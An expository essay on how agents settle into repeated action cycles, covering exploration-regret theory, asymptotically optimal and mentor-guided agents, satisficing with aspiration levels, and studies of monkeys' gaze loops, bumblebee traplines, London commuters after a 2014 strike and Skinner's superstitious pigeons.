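The logarithm comes from balancing the loss from testing a worse option against the loss from abandoning a better one. After n tests, the chance that a better option would have looked as bad as this one is roughly e^(−nK). Abandoning a better option could lose the agent an amount proportional to T. To keep the expected loss small, e^(−nK) has to shrink about as fast as 1/T, so n must be about (ln T)/K. As T grows, an old mistake could lose the agent more, so it has to check again. An agent that wanted only to stay above some aspiration level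 could stop testing much sooner.

Tranos and Proutiere prove a similar bound for worlds where each action leads to a definite next state but the rewards are random. There the agent has to test whole cycles. If no two cycles share a move, it must make all the moves in a worse cycle equally often, because it can't repeat one without going round the rest. In the two cases Tranos and Proutiere work out exactly, the bound has the same form as Lai and Robbins's, which they think suggests that having to travel from state to state need not make learning harder.

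An agent can reach the best long-run average with a simple schedule of tests. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, Francetich and Kreps (2019) study a person who chooses a set of tools at each step and sees how well they perform. The person starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the person picks every tool, which reveals as much as possible. At all other steps, the person picks the set that currently looks best. Because the tests never stop, the person learns with probability one which hypothesis is true. Because the tests become rarer, with only 20 in the first million steps, their effect on the long-run average disappears.

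The schedule guarantees the long-run average, but not that the agent will reach it quickly. Suppose an agent compares a certain reward of 0.5 with an option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. After a million steps, it has run only 20 scheduled tests of that option, far fewer than the 690 in the example above. If it relies only on those tests, there is a 13% chance that fewer than half of them have succeeded and that it wrongly prefers the certain reward.

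Francetich and Kreps also point out that the two standards conflict. An agent that discounts future rewards and chooses optimally always has some chance of settling on a worse option, so its expected regret grows without limit. In their simulations, two methods that do very well in the long run could do worse under discounting than rules that weigh what the agent gives up with each test. One was *Thompson sampling*, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. The other acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible. An impatient agent may therefore test too much if it follows a schedule that suits a patient one.

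An agent can also lose more by testing a poor loop for too long. Many standard algorithms keep to a policy until they have doubled the number of times they have taken one of its actions in some state. An agent that has already gone round a poor loop 1,000 times may go round it another 1,000 times at the next test, so its lapses get longer as it learns more. Boone and Gaujal prove that under this rule the loss during a lapse grows in proportion to the time since the lapse began. They propose a different stopping rule under which the loss grows only logarithmically.

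An agent that follows any of these methods repeats its best cycle for longer and longer stretches but runs a test after each stretch, so it never settles into an action cycle in the strict sense. If it stops testing, it loses the guarantee that its cycle is the best, unless it can rule out every confusing world.

### Agents that must do well in every world

So far the agent has faced a short list of states or options. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether an agent could eventually do well in every deterministic, computable world (one whose behaviour a program could generate). They define two standards for agents that discount future rewards. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current situation. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between those two values approaches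 zero when averaged over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

No agent meets the strong standard if its actions are a fixed function of its history and its discount function is computable. Suppose the only actions are "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives none. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that chooses "down" three times in a row loses more than a quarter of the value it could have had. To meet the strong standard, it must stop doing so at some point. A second world is the same up to that point, but after three more "downs" in a row, every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent gets the same results in both worlds, so it makes the same choices and never gets the larger reward.

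An agent that is itself a program without access to random numbers cannot meet even the weak standard. For any such program, there is a world that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program would choose. The program receives nothing there, while an agent that always chose a different action would receive the maximum reward at every step. Lattimore and Hutter reply that this world is about as complicated as the agent and works against it, so we can infer little from it about worlds that aren't designed to defeat the agent. Real randomness might also help, because the agent's choices would then be unpredictable.

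If the agent doesn't have to be a program, it can meet the weak standard with an ordinary discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of possible worlds and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln t steps. The bursts have to get longer because otherwise the best reward could require a sequence of actions slightly longer than any burst. This doesn't work if the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. In some worlds, the agent could then find the reward only through a test as long as its whole life so far, and it would lose too much reward if it kept making such tests.

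Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard with an ordinary discount factor. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because Inq decides at random when to explore. Its chance of starting a test approaches zero, so at almost any moment its expected reward is close to the best available. But another test always remains possible, so no one can design a world that relies on Inq never choosing "down" three times in a row.

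### Mistakes that cannot be undone

These standards compare an agent only with what is still possible from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no available action is better. Much of the theory of learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state. That assumption holds in the three-room flat, but it would fail if one of the doors led to a stairwell the agent couldn't climb back up.

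Cohen and colleagues prove that where mistakes can be permanent, exploring enough to meet either standard is fatal. They first show that an agent that meets the strong standard must keep trying every plan for ever. Suppose it has tried some plan, such as driving down the stairs, n times. In some possible world that matches the real one so far, trying the plan once more brings the highest reward for ever. If the agent never tried again, it would do badly in that world, and the strong standard requires it to do well in every world. The same argument applies for every n.

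If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. Because the attempts never stop, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it loses the ability to carry out the plan. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability *incapacitated*. For agents that meet only the weak standard, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which the dangerous plan may remain available but only on increasingly rare occasions.

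The proof assumes that no behavior in the real world can earn the agent nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that could do so could stop exploring. This assumption is mild, and the known agents that meet these standards explore in the same dangerous way even without it. Requiring the agent to do well in every computable world is a much stronger condition. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would make it possible to fly. The child didn't try, and so could never be sure that jumping wouldn't have led to something wonderful. A person who knows a little physics can dismiss this possibility, as can a robot whose designers have told it about the danger of falling down stairs. The theorem therefore applies to agents that rule nothing out beforehand. It shows that an agent in a dangerous world needs some knowledge that it didn't get from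 its own tests, but it doesn't show that all exploration is fatal.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor, such as a person, choose some of its actions. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. Over time it defers less and less, and they prove that its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. In a simple simulated world with permanent mistakes, it did better than both its mentor and the agents that meet the stricter standards. But the guarantee only compares Mentee with its mentor, who may never have tried the best cycle either. Other designs allow only actions that the agent can probably reverse. A robot built this way would avoid the stairs, so it would never find out whether a better cycle existed on the floor below.

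## When is it reasonable to stop at good enough?

An agent can reasonably stop at good enough when more searching probably wouldn't be worthwhile, or when the agent knows too little to work out what it would gain. An agent that wants the best long-run average usually has to keep testing forever, but one that wants only a good enough cycle can stop when it finds one. *Satisficing* means searching until an option meets a threshold, called the agent's *aspiration level*, and then stopping. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it a year later.

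Simon objected that economists assumed people had knowledge and computing power that nobody has. A chess player who looks sixteen moves ahead, eight by each side, faces about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two trial positions, Simon cut the number to fewer than 100 by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

### The first cycle that passes

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, write Simon's procedure as three steps:

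1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Try options one at a time, and choose the first that meets the level.
3. If none has met it within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

They also describe a 1971 model of firms that helps explain why an agent might keep repeating a cycle. In the model, a firm keeps its routine as long as the results stay above its aspiration level, and looks for another only when they fall below it.

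Suppose the robot in the three-room flat settles for a cycle that earns enough of its owner's points. Of the flat's eight simple cycles, the two shuttles through the study earn 3 points a minute, the two circuits earn 2, and the other four earn nothing. The robot tries the cycles in random order, gives each the same amount of time, and judges each by its average points per minute over whole rounds.

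| Aspiration level | Cycles that pass | Cycles tried, on average | Points a minute, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 3 | 0 | Never stops | 1.25 |

With a level of 2, the outcome depends on the order of search. A robot that happens to try a circuit first keeps it and never learns about the better shuttle, which is another way that learning can be incomplete. Simon remarked that it is hard to predict which of several winning moves a chess player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will examine them.

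With a level between 2 and 3, satisficing is the same as optimising, because only the best cycles pass. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) suggests a level halfway between the best and second-best options, which here is 2.5. Even if the robot knows this level, it still has to search for the cycles that meet it. With a level above 3, the robot switches forever and does no better on average than a robot that accepts whatever it tries first.

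Random rewards make the test harder because a good option can look bad for a while. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) restates a simple rule from Michel and colleagues. The agent tries every option once. Then, if any option's average so far meets the level, the agent picks the option with the highest average, and otherwise it picks at random. If a bad option starts with a lucky run, its average falls as more results come in, and the agent stops picking it. The random picks can also return the agent to a good option that started badly, as long as no other option meets the level.

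If some option's true average lies above the level, this agent's total expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, so it eventually stops choosing unsatisfactory options. The limit is higher when the best option is only slightly above the level. The guarantee may not hold if rewards change over time, and the same paper establishes it for that case only under extra conditions, such as one option staying above the level throughout.

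If no option reaches the level, the rule picks at random most of the time. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) describes an algorithm that avoids this for agents with limited resources. Its total shortfall also has a fixed limit when the level is attainable, and its average reward still approaches that of the best policy when the level isn't.

### A level that moves

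Simon expected the aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. As the level falls, some option eventually meets it and the search ends. A more persistent agent lowers its level less and considers a wider range of options.

In a single agent, a level that starts too high and falls slowly can lead to the best cycle. As the robot's level falls from above 3, the cycles that earn 3 are the first to meet it. The robot will settle on one of these cycles if it tries one before its level drops to 2.

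The level can also apply to changes in performance. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), it is a moving average of past improvements and declines, so after a run of declines a manager may accept another. Accepting a decline is sometimes useful. For example, it could free the robot that was stuck in the kitchen because no single change to its table would raise its score.

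Many formal models let the level track the agent's own results. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, uses the rule

new level = λ × old level + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher λ makes the level move more slowly. The agent repeats any action that met its level. Otherwise it switches with a probability that grows with the shortfall.

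Under this rule, a disappointed agent may keep repeating the same cycle until its standards fall to what it is getting. Suppose the robot is on the worthless shuttle between kitchen and hall with a level of 2, and after each round its chance of switching is a tenth of the shortfall. The chance that it never switches is 65% if λ is 0.5, 12% if λ is 0.9, and less than one in a billion if λ is 0.99.

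Napel applies the rule to two players who divide a sum of money. The first player offers either an equal split, worth 2 to each, or an unequal one, worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second. The second player can reject the unequal split, and then both get nothing. If nothing disturbs the players, they always settle into a routine in which each expects exactly what they get, even if that routine can be one where both get nothing every time.

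Rare random shifts in the players' levels, called *trembles*, free them from this routine if the levels otherwise move slowly. A player whose level jumps up becomes dissatisfied and tries something else, which may well satisfy both players. They are then unlikely to return to the routine, because their levels would take a very long time to sink to zero and one of them would probably switch first. In Napel's simulation with λ at 0.8 and a tremble for each player about once in 20 rounds, the players got nothing in only 1.5% of rounds.

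Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) earlier studied the same rule in games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the levels move slowly and trembles are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Two players who always chose the best reply would defect every time, so here a pair of satisficers does better than a pair of maximisers.

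A moving aspiration level works less well when rewards are random and the agent reacts to each one separately. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, find that adjusting the level can stop an agent from being dissatisfied with even its best option, but also leads to *probability matching*, in which the agent divides its choices among the options instead of always choosing the best one.

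For example, suppose option A gives 1 point 60% of the time, option B gives 1 point 40% of the time, and both otherwise give nothing. If the agent's level is anywhere between 0 and 1, every zero disappoints it, and it then switches with some fixed probability. It is disappointed 40% of the time with A and 60% with B, so it spends 60% of its time on A. It averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, whereas always choosing A would average 0.6. It also never stops switching. An agent with a level of 0.5 that judged each option by its running average, as in Michel and colleagues' rule, would eventually stay with A.

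### What the best searcher would do

Suppose the values of the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. The agent learns an option's value only by looking, and it can go back to any option it has seen. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, shows that the agent should look again as long as the expected gain from one more look exceeds its cost. If the best value so far is u, the expected gain is

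∫ (x − u) dx, from u to 1, = (1 − u)²/2.

This equals 0.02 when u = 0.8, so the agent should stop as soon as it finds a value of 0.8 or more. One look in five succeeds, so the search takes five looks on average, provided the options don't run out. The accepted values average 0.9, and subtracting 0.1 for the five looks leaves 0.8. This matches the threshold because an agent holding exactly 0.8 is indifferent between keeping it and continuing to search.

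| Aspiration level | Looks, on average | Value found, on average | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The best threshold stays the same throughout the search, so an agent that stops at the first option worth at least 0.8 is following the optimal policy, as judged before the search begins. The threshold doesn't have to be exact, because any value from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the agent with at least 0.75, but one that is far too high is worse than having no threshold.

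An agent that will repeat its choice should set a much higher standard for stopping. If it will use the option 100 times and still loses 0.02 per look, the gain from a better option is 100 times as large, and the best level at which to stop rises to 0.98. So an agent choosing a cycle to repeat for life has good reason to search longer than one choosing a single meal.

According to Dean, the best level falls as looking takes more effort and does not depend on the number of options. In an experiment Dean describes, people chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and tried to find one with a high total. Their estimated levels were lower when the sums were longer, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory they also rose with the number of options, from 9.54 for ten short sums to 15.54 for forty.

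The calculation is harder for an agent that doesn't know the distribution of values. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, prove that it should still stop once its best value so far exceeds some threshold, but the threshold may change with each option it examines. In their example, either every option is worth 1, or nearly all are worth 3 and one in 10,000 is worth 2. An agent that finds a 1 should stop, because every other option is also worth 1, but an agent that finds a 2 should continue, because the next option is almost certainly worth 3. A fixed threshold low enough to accept the 1 would also accept the 2.

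### Is satisficing only optimisation with costs counted?

Dean's derivation and Simon's own appendix about a person selling a house both suggest that satisficing can be a form of optimising. In the appendix, offers arrive day by day, and the seller sets a lowest acceptable price for each day. The best minimum for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from tomorrow on. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2017), in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, likewise prove that several satisficing problems are equivalent to standard problems in which the agent maximises something else. Designers who want to optimise may also prefer satisficing, because learning which action is best can take far more information than an impatient agent can use. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* therefore proposes a version of Thompson sampling that aims for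 a nearly optimal action.

Simon drew a different lesson from the house sale. To calculate the right price, the seller needs almost complete information about future offers. A seller without it will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Simon's central claim is that an agent "does not in general know" the costs of finding more options. It could try to estimate them, but estimating takes effort, and so does deciding how much effort to spend on it. Artinger and colleagues credit this regress to Conlisk. The agent can end it only by using a rule that it hasn't optimised.

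An agent can sometimes set a good threshold with less knowledge than Simon's argument implies. In the *secretary problem*, an agent sees a known number of options in random order, can't go back to one it has passed up, and wants the best one. Its best simple rule is to pass up the first 37% and then take the first option that is better than all of those. The agent has to know how many options there are, but not how their values are distributed.

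Choices alone can't show whether someone satisfices. Dean notes that if the order of search can vary, satisficing is consistent with any set of choices, because every option might have been good enough and the chosen one might have come first. If the order is always the same, a satisficer's choices look like a maximiser's. Researchers therefore have to observe the search itself, just as they have to look inside an agent to find out whether it has a final goal.

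Artinger and colleagues argue that the choice between optimising and satisficing depends on what the agent knows and can calculate. When an agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and can do the calculation, satisficing can at best match optimisation. When nobody can list the outcomes, there is no optimum to calculate, and a simple rule may do better because it requires estimating fewer quantities from scarce data. Used-car dealers, for instance, start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, sooner where there are more competitors. Across 60 data sets, a rule based only on the time since a customer's last purchase, or a similar event, predicted the next one better than machine-learning methods did.

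The car dealers illustrate Simon's procedure well, but the prediction tests are only indirect evidence about it, because predicting a purchase isn't the same as searching for a routine. In another comparison the survey cites, simple rules lost their advantage as the amount of data grew. An agent that lives in stable surroundings for long enough may therefore do better by calculating its threshold.

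The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because optimality is a property of the results of satisficing, not of the procedure itself. In the example above, a level of 0.8 is optimal whether the agent calculated it, inherited it or found it by luck. But only an agent that calculated it was optimising, and to do that it had to know how much each look reduces the payoff and how the values are spread, which a robot in an unfamiliar flat wouldn't know.

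### Where would the level come from?

An agent without a final goal may have no way to find the right level for "good enough". Every rule for adjusting that level compares it with a payoff, and an agent that values nothing has no payoffs. Such an agent keeps the first cycle it falls into if it treats everything as satisfactory, and never settles if it treats nothing as satisfactory.

A bodily need can define both a payoff and the level of it that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* gives the example of an animal that has to find food about once every two days, and so needs a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time. Keeping the battery charged could be a similar test for the robot. Four of the five routines compared earlier pass this test, and the robot would keep whichever of the four it tried first. But if the robot seeks to stay charged for its own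 sake, it has a final goal.

The level may also come from other agents. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) studies players who adapt to experience instead of maximising a utility function, and who either inherit their levels socially or develop them slowly. A designer could similarly set a level for the robot by adding a line to its table that makes it try a new routine whenever its battery falls below a fifth. The robot would then search, settle and search again as a satisficer does, without wanting anything. In the three-room flat, a fifth of the battery is two moves, enough to reach the charger from any room. In a larger flat, the robot might run out of power before it found a better routine.

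## How good are the cycles that animals and people settle into?

Animals and people often settle into cycles close to the best available, but they also miss better ones that they could have found by trying something else. The evidence comes from monkeys, bumblebees, London commuters and pigeons. It can show how good a cycle is likely to be when an agent finds it without instruction, but not how an agent without a final goal behaves, because all of them wanted either food or a quick journey to work.

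### Monkeys scanning a grid

In *Optimal habits can develop spontaneously through sensitivity to local cost*, Desrochers, Jin and colleagues (2010) showed two untrained macaques, G and Y, a grid of four or nine green dots on a screen. Each monkey could look anywhere within the grid. After one to two seconds, the computer picked a random dot as the target without signaling that it had done so. When the monkey's gaze reached that dot, the grid vanished and a reward followed. The reward was always the same, so a monkey could do better only by moving its eyes less before it found the target.

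Nobody taught the monkeys how to scan, although the researchers made the task easier in the early sessions. Both monkeys began to repeat loops of glances that started and ended on the same dot. For months, they used one loop for a while, then switched to another. On the four-dot grid, the average reward and average distance per session levelled off within 20 sessions, but the loops kept changing and the eye movements became steadily more predictable.

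Desrochers and colleagues used a computer search to find the shortest loop that visits every dot once. On the four-dot grid, both monkeys ended up using this loop. On the nine-dot grid, monkey G used the sixth best loop for a period before reaching the shortest, and monkey Y ended with the fifth best.

The four-dot result is less impressive than it sounds, because four dots allow only six full loops. The two shortest go round the edge of the square, one in each direction, so a monkey that picked a loop at random would have a one in three chance of picking one of these. A three-by-three grid allows 40,320 loops, and only 16 of them, or one in 2,520, are shortest, so luck can hardly explain G's result.

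These loops were the best only in comparison with other full loops. The computer never chose a target during the first second of a trial, so a monkey could have kept its eyes still for that second and lost nothing. Neither monkey did, and both moved their eyes about as often in the first second as in the last. Trials typically lasted between 1.5 and 4 seconds, so the monkeys wasted a good part of their effort.

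The monkeys' loops kept improving after the session averages had levelled off, and the explanation seems to lie in differences between one trial and the next. Let P(k) be the list of probabilities with which a monkey looked from each dot to each other dot in trial k, and let Δ(k) = P(k) − P(k − 1) be the change since the trial before. If the eyes travelled less in trial k than in trial k − 1, a monkey that learns from cost should change its scanning in the same direction again. Desrochers and colleagues measured this with

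S = Δ(k)·Δ(k + 1) / (|Δ(k)| |Δ(k + 1)|),

which is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. Larger savings in distance went with higher values of S, for both monkeys and on both grids.

The correlation was weak, but too consistent to be chance. A short scan often means only that the target happened to be near where the monkey looked first, so a single trial gives little information about the loop. Over thousands of trials, the luck averages out and the small advantage of a shorter loop adds up. This may be why learning took so long. The analysis of monkey Y on nine dots alone covers 54,214 trials.

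Desrochers and colleagues also simulated a learner that varied its scanning slightly at random on every trial. If the distance was shorter than on the previous trial, the learner shifted its average tendencies towards the variation it had just tried, and otherwise away from it. It settled into the same loops as the monkeys, though some runs took long detours. A learner can therefore find the best loop just by comparing each trial with the one before, without the innate drive toward optimality that Desrochers and colleagues suggest monkeys may have.

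### Bumblebees with five flowers

A bee that collects nectar from several flowers and returns to its nest faces a version of the *travelling salesman problem*, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012) tested seven bumblebees, one at a time, on five artificial flowers. The flowers stood at the corners of a pentagon with 50-metre sides, too far apart for a bee to see one from another. Each held a fifth of the nectar the bee could carry, and the researchers refilled them after every trip.

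The bees needed about eight trips on average to find all five flowers. Each bee's most common order first appeared after about 18 trips. Six of the seven bees had stabilised on that order after about 30 trips, meaning that they used it on at least three trips in a row at the end of the day. Of the 5! = 120 possible orders, the two shortest go round the pentagon clockwise or anticlockwise. All seven bees chose one of these, four clockwise and three anticlockwise. They followed their most common order on just 27% of their trips, because they spent most of the day learning.

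Even a bee that visits the flowers in the best order can fly further than it needs to. Five experienced bees tracked by radar flew 458 metres on average, although the shortest possible route was 312 metres. They had still improved a lot, since an inexperienced bee flew 1,953 metres on its first trip.

No bee could have tried all 120 orders in a day of about 29 trips. Lihoreau and colleagues explain the bees' success with a simple rule. A simulated bee starts with a preference for nearby flowers. If a trip includes all five flowers and is shorter than any earlier trip that did, the bee doubles its tendency to make each move in it. The shortest length so far works like an aspiration level that only gets stricter. Simulated bees settled on a best order after 20 to 25 trips, whereas a bee that shuffled its route at random and kept only the improvements would need about 100.

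The researchers then removed the flower furthest from the nest and put a new one elsewhere. They followed three of the bees for eight more trips each. The bees kept visiting the empty place at the same point in their sequence. The four remaining flowers weren't enough to fill them, so on a third of their trips they flew the whole circuit again, sometimes twice. On the first trip after the change, they flew 971 metres on average, up from 456. They also made slow looping flights to search for food, each bee in its own part of the field. One bee found the new flower on its first trip and soon worked it into a new shortest route. The other two never found it. An established cycle can therefore outlast the conditions that made it good, although these bees started to explore when it stopped filling them.

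### When the nearest flower is the wrong one

In the pentagon, a bee that always flies to the nearest unvisited flower also goes round the edge, so the layout can't show whether bees follow that rule or look for the shortest route. *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees* (Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues, 2017) used a layout in which the two routes differ. The nest and five feeders formed a narrow hexagon, with some feeders on opposite sides only 25 metres apart and neighbours along the edge 50 metres apart. The shortest route still went round the edge and measured 300 metres. A bee that always chose the nearest unvisited feeder would crisscross the hexagon and fly 347 metres.

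Only one of the six bees used the shortest route, on 15 of its 47 trips. Two never visited all five feeders. The other four each repeated an order on three trips in a row, but later varied it. If we count return visits to emptied feeders, no bee flew the same sequence twice in a row. So by the strict definition, these bees never settled into an action cycle.

Over the first day, the average trip of the four bees with enough data fell from 1,016 to 539 metres. Most of the saving came from fewer excursions beyond the feeders, and the rest largely from straighter flight. The orders in which the bees visited the feeders got no shorter. The bees settled on the first few stops of a trip early but kept varying the later ones. After a night in the nest, three bees explored more again, which may reflect forgetting or a habit of checking for new food in the morning. Kembro, Lihoreau and colleagues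 (2019), in *Bumblebees learn foraging routes through exploitation–exploration cycles*, describe route learning as a repeated alternation between exploring and using known routes.

An earlier indoor experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes* (2011), Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues let eight bees make 80 trips each among six flowers in a room. A shortest route was the most common route for six bees and the second most common for the other two. The bees took the nearest-flower route on only 0.3% of trips. The results may differ because the nearest-flower route was about 37% longer than the shortest route in the room, but only 16% longer in the hexagon. However, the experiments also differed in scale, number of flowers and whether a bee could see one flower from another, and both were small studies, so this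 explanation is only a guess.

Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013), in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*, used the bees' learning rule to predict how often bees would find the best route. They simulated three layouts of ten flowers that another group had already tested with real bees. The nearest flower usually lay straight ahead in the easiest layout, while in the hardest a bee had to turn to reach it.

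| Layout of ten flowers | Simulated bees that settled on a best route within 65 trips | Real bees that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest flower straight ahead | about 80% | 3 of 6 |
| Distance and direction unrelated | about 10% | 1 of 5 |
| Nearest flower requires a turn | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The order of the results matches, but this is a loose test because there were so few real bees that many other success rates would fit as well. Reynolds and colleagues also adjusted how strongly a short trip reinforces its moves, since a factor of about 2 suits bees in a field and about 1.1 suits bees in a room. They interpret the difference as motivation, because a detour takes more effort when flowers are far apart.

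With more flowers, the rule rarely finds the shortest route, though its routes can still be good. For ten or fewer flowers in random positions, the simulated bees' average route was less than 25% longer than the shortest. With 20 flowers, Reynolds and colleagues couldn't compute the shortest route, but they found that swapping two flowers in a bee's best route would shorten it in 98.5% of cases.

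### Commuters during a strike

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) examines whether they went back to their old journeys afterwards. A commuter who kept the new journey when the old one was available again presumably preferred it and had failed to find it before.

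Larcom and colleagues used four weeks of data from electronic travel cards, which record where and when each passenger enters and leaves the network but not the route. They counted as commuters the passengers who travelled between 7 and 10 in the morning on all 18 normal working days and on at least one day of the strike. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the pair of stations that person had used most often before the strike. The final sample was 18,113 people.

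Some commuters change their journeys even without a strike, so the researchers compared those who changed journeys during the strike with those who didn't. All 6,946 commuters in the comparison had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On the last day of the data, eight days after the strike ended, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher in the group that had changed. The researchers' summary that about one commuter in 20 stuck with a new route is based on this figure, which is the difference between the two groups, not the share of all commuters who switched. Eight days is also too short to show that anyone switched for good.

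People who changed journeys during the strike may have been more flexible from the start than those who didn't, and might have switched anyway. Another comparison avoids this problem by grouping commuters by whether the strike closed a station at either end of their usual journey, which they couldn't control. The gap is then 2.6 points. That may be too low, because commuters who normally changed trains at a station that closed are counted in the comparison group. The true effect could well lie between the two estimates.

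Commuters might also have kept the new journey out of habit, because they had just repeated it, but a habit that grows with repetition alone should have returned them to the old one, which they had repeated far more often. Larcom and colleagues describe a commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf who tried a different starting station during the strike, alternated between the two stations for a while afterwards, and then settled on the new one. This commuter seems to have been comparing the stations rather than acting out of habit, though this is only one case.

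Lack of information fits the data better. The London Tube map distorts distances, and in most tests the strike had a larger effect on commuters whose stations were in more distorted parts of the map. Commuters on slow lines also seem to have been more likely to switch. The map doesn't show how fast trains run, so passengers may learn that their line is slow only by trying another.

### Did the commuters experiment too little?

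Commuters who had missed a better route might still have been right not to look for one, if they stood to lose more by looking than they would gain. Larcom and colleagues test this by comparing the expected gain from trying another route with the likely loss. After the strike, the commuters it had forced to change their journeys saved an average of about 20 seconds each way compared with the rest, or 40 seconds a day. This average includes those who found nothing better.

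Larcom and colleagues valued the saving of 40 seconds a day at about £380. They used an estimate that cutting a commute by 44 minutes a day is worth about 35% of a month's pay, assumed that the saving would last four years, and discounted it at 4% a year. If commuters had been searching optimally, trying the most promising alternative for one day would have had to cost them more than £380, which the researchers find implausible. They conclude that people experiment too little and that the strike probably did more good than harm. Affected commuters lost an average of 4.5 minutes each way for two days, and at 40 seconds a day they would make up that time in 27 working days.

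The £380 estimate is not robust. More than half of the 20 seconds reflects longer journeys in the comparison group after the strike, rather than shorter journeys among those who had changed. People also probably don't value 40 seconds at exactly one sixty-sixth of what they would pay for 44 minutes. If we value the time at an average London wage after tax, about £13 an hour, the gain falls to roughly £125, and halving the time saved brings it to about £60. Even £60 is a lot to pay to avoid one unfamiliar morning, so the argument still holds.

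A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes commuters expected the gain that the data later revealed. If they thought a better route was unlikely, staying put may have been optimal given their beliefs, even though it wasn't in fact. That would make this a case of incomplete learning. Larcom and colleagues mention overly pessimistic beliefs as a possible cause, and in the abstract of the published version they write that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour. This wording is more defensible because it allows for the possibility that modest costs and mistaken beliefs together explain it.

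We also can't infer that everyone who went back to their old route already had the best one. Trains were crowded and infrequent during the strike, which made alternatives hard to judge, and most people would have tried only one or two.

### Pigeons and useless rituals

A cycle can also persist when it makes no difference to the reward. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) described giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did. In the best-known version, the food was available for five seconds every 15 seconds. All but two birds developed a clear repeated action. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* lists turning anticlockwise, tossing the head, and stepping or hopping from side to side. A bird typically repeated its action five or six times between feedings. It would have received just as much food by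 standing still, so in terms of effort the routine was worse than doing nothing.

Skinner's explanation was accidental reward. Whatever a bird happens to be doing when food arrives becomes more frequent, so the bird is more likely to be doing it the next time food arrives, which strengthens the action further. Skinner thought the food only had to come soon after the action, even if the action didn't cause it to arrive.

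Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and watched the birds more closely. Their pigeons settled into a reliable sequence between feedings. Soon after food they performed various *interim activities*, and as the next food approached they switched to a *terminal response*, usually pecking. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, explains why accidental reward does not easily account for this. One bird often did something other than peck just before food, and Skinner's account predicts that this action should have grown stronger. Instead, pecking at the wall by the food dispenser abruptly replaced it and remained the main response for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made similar switches. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded instead that regular food brings out behaviour that pigeons already have for finding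 and eating food.

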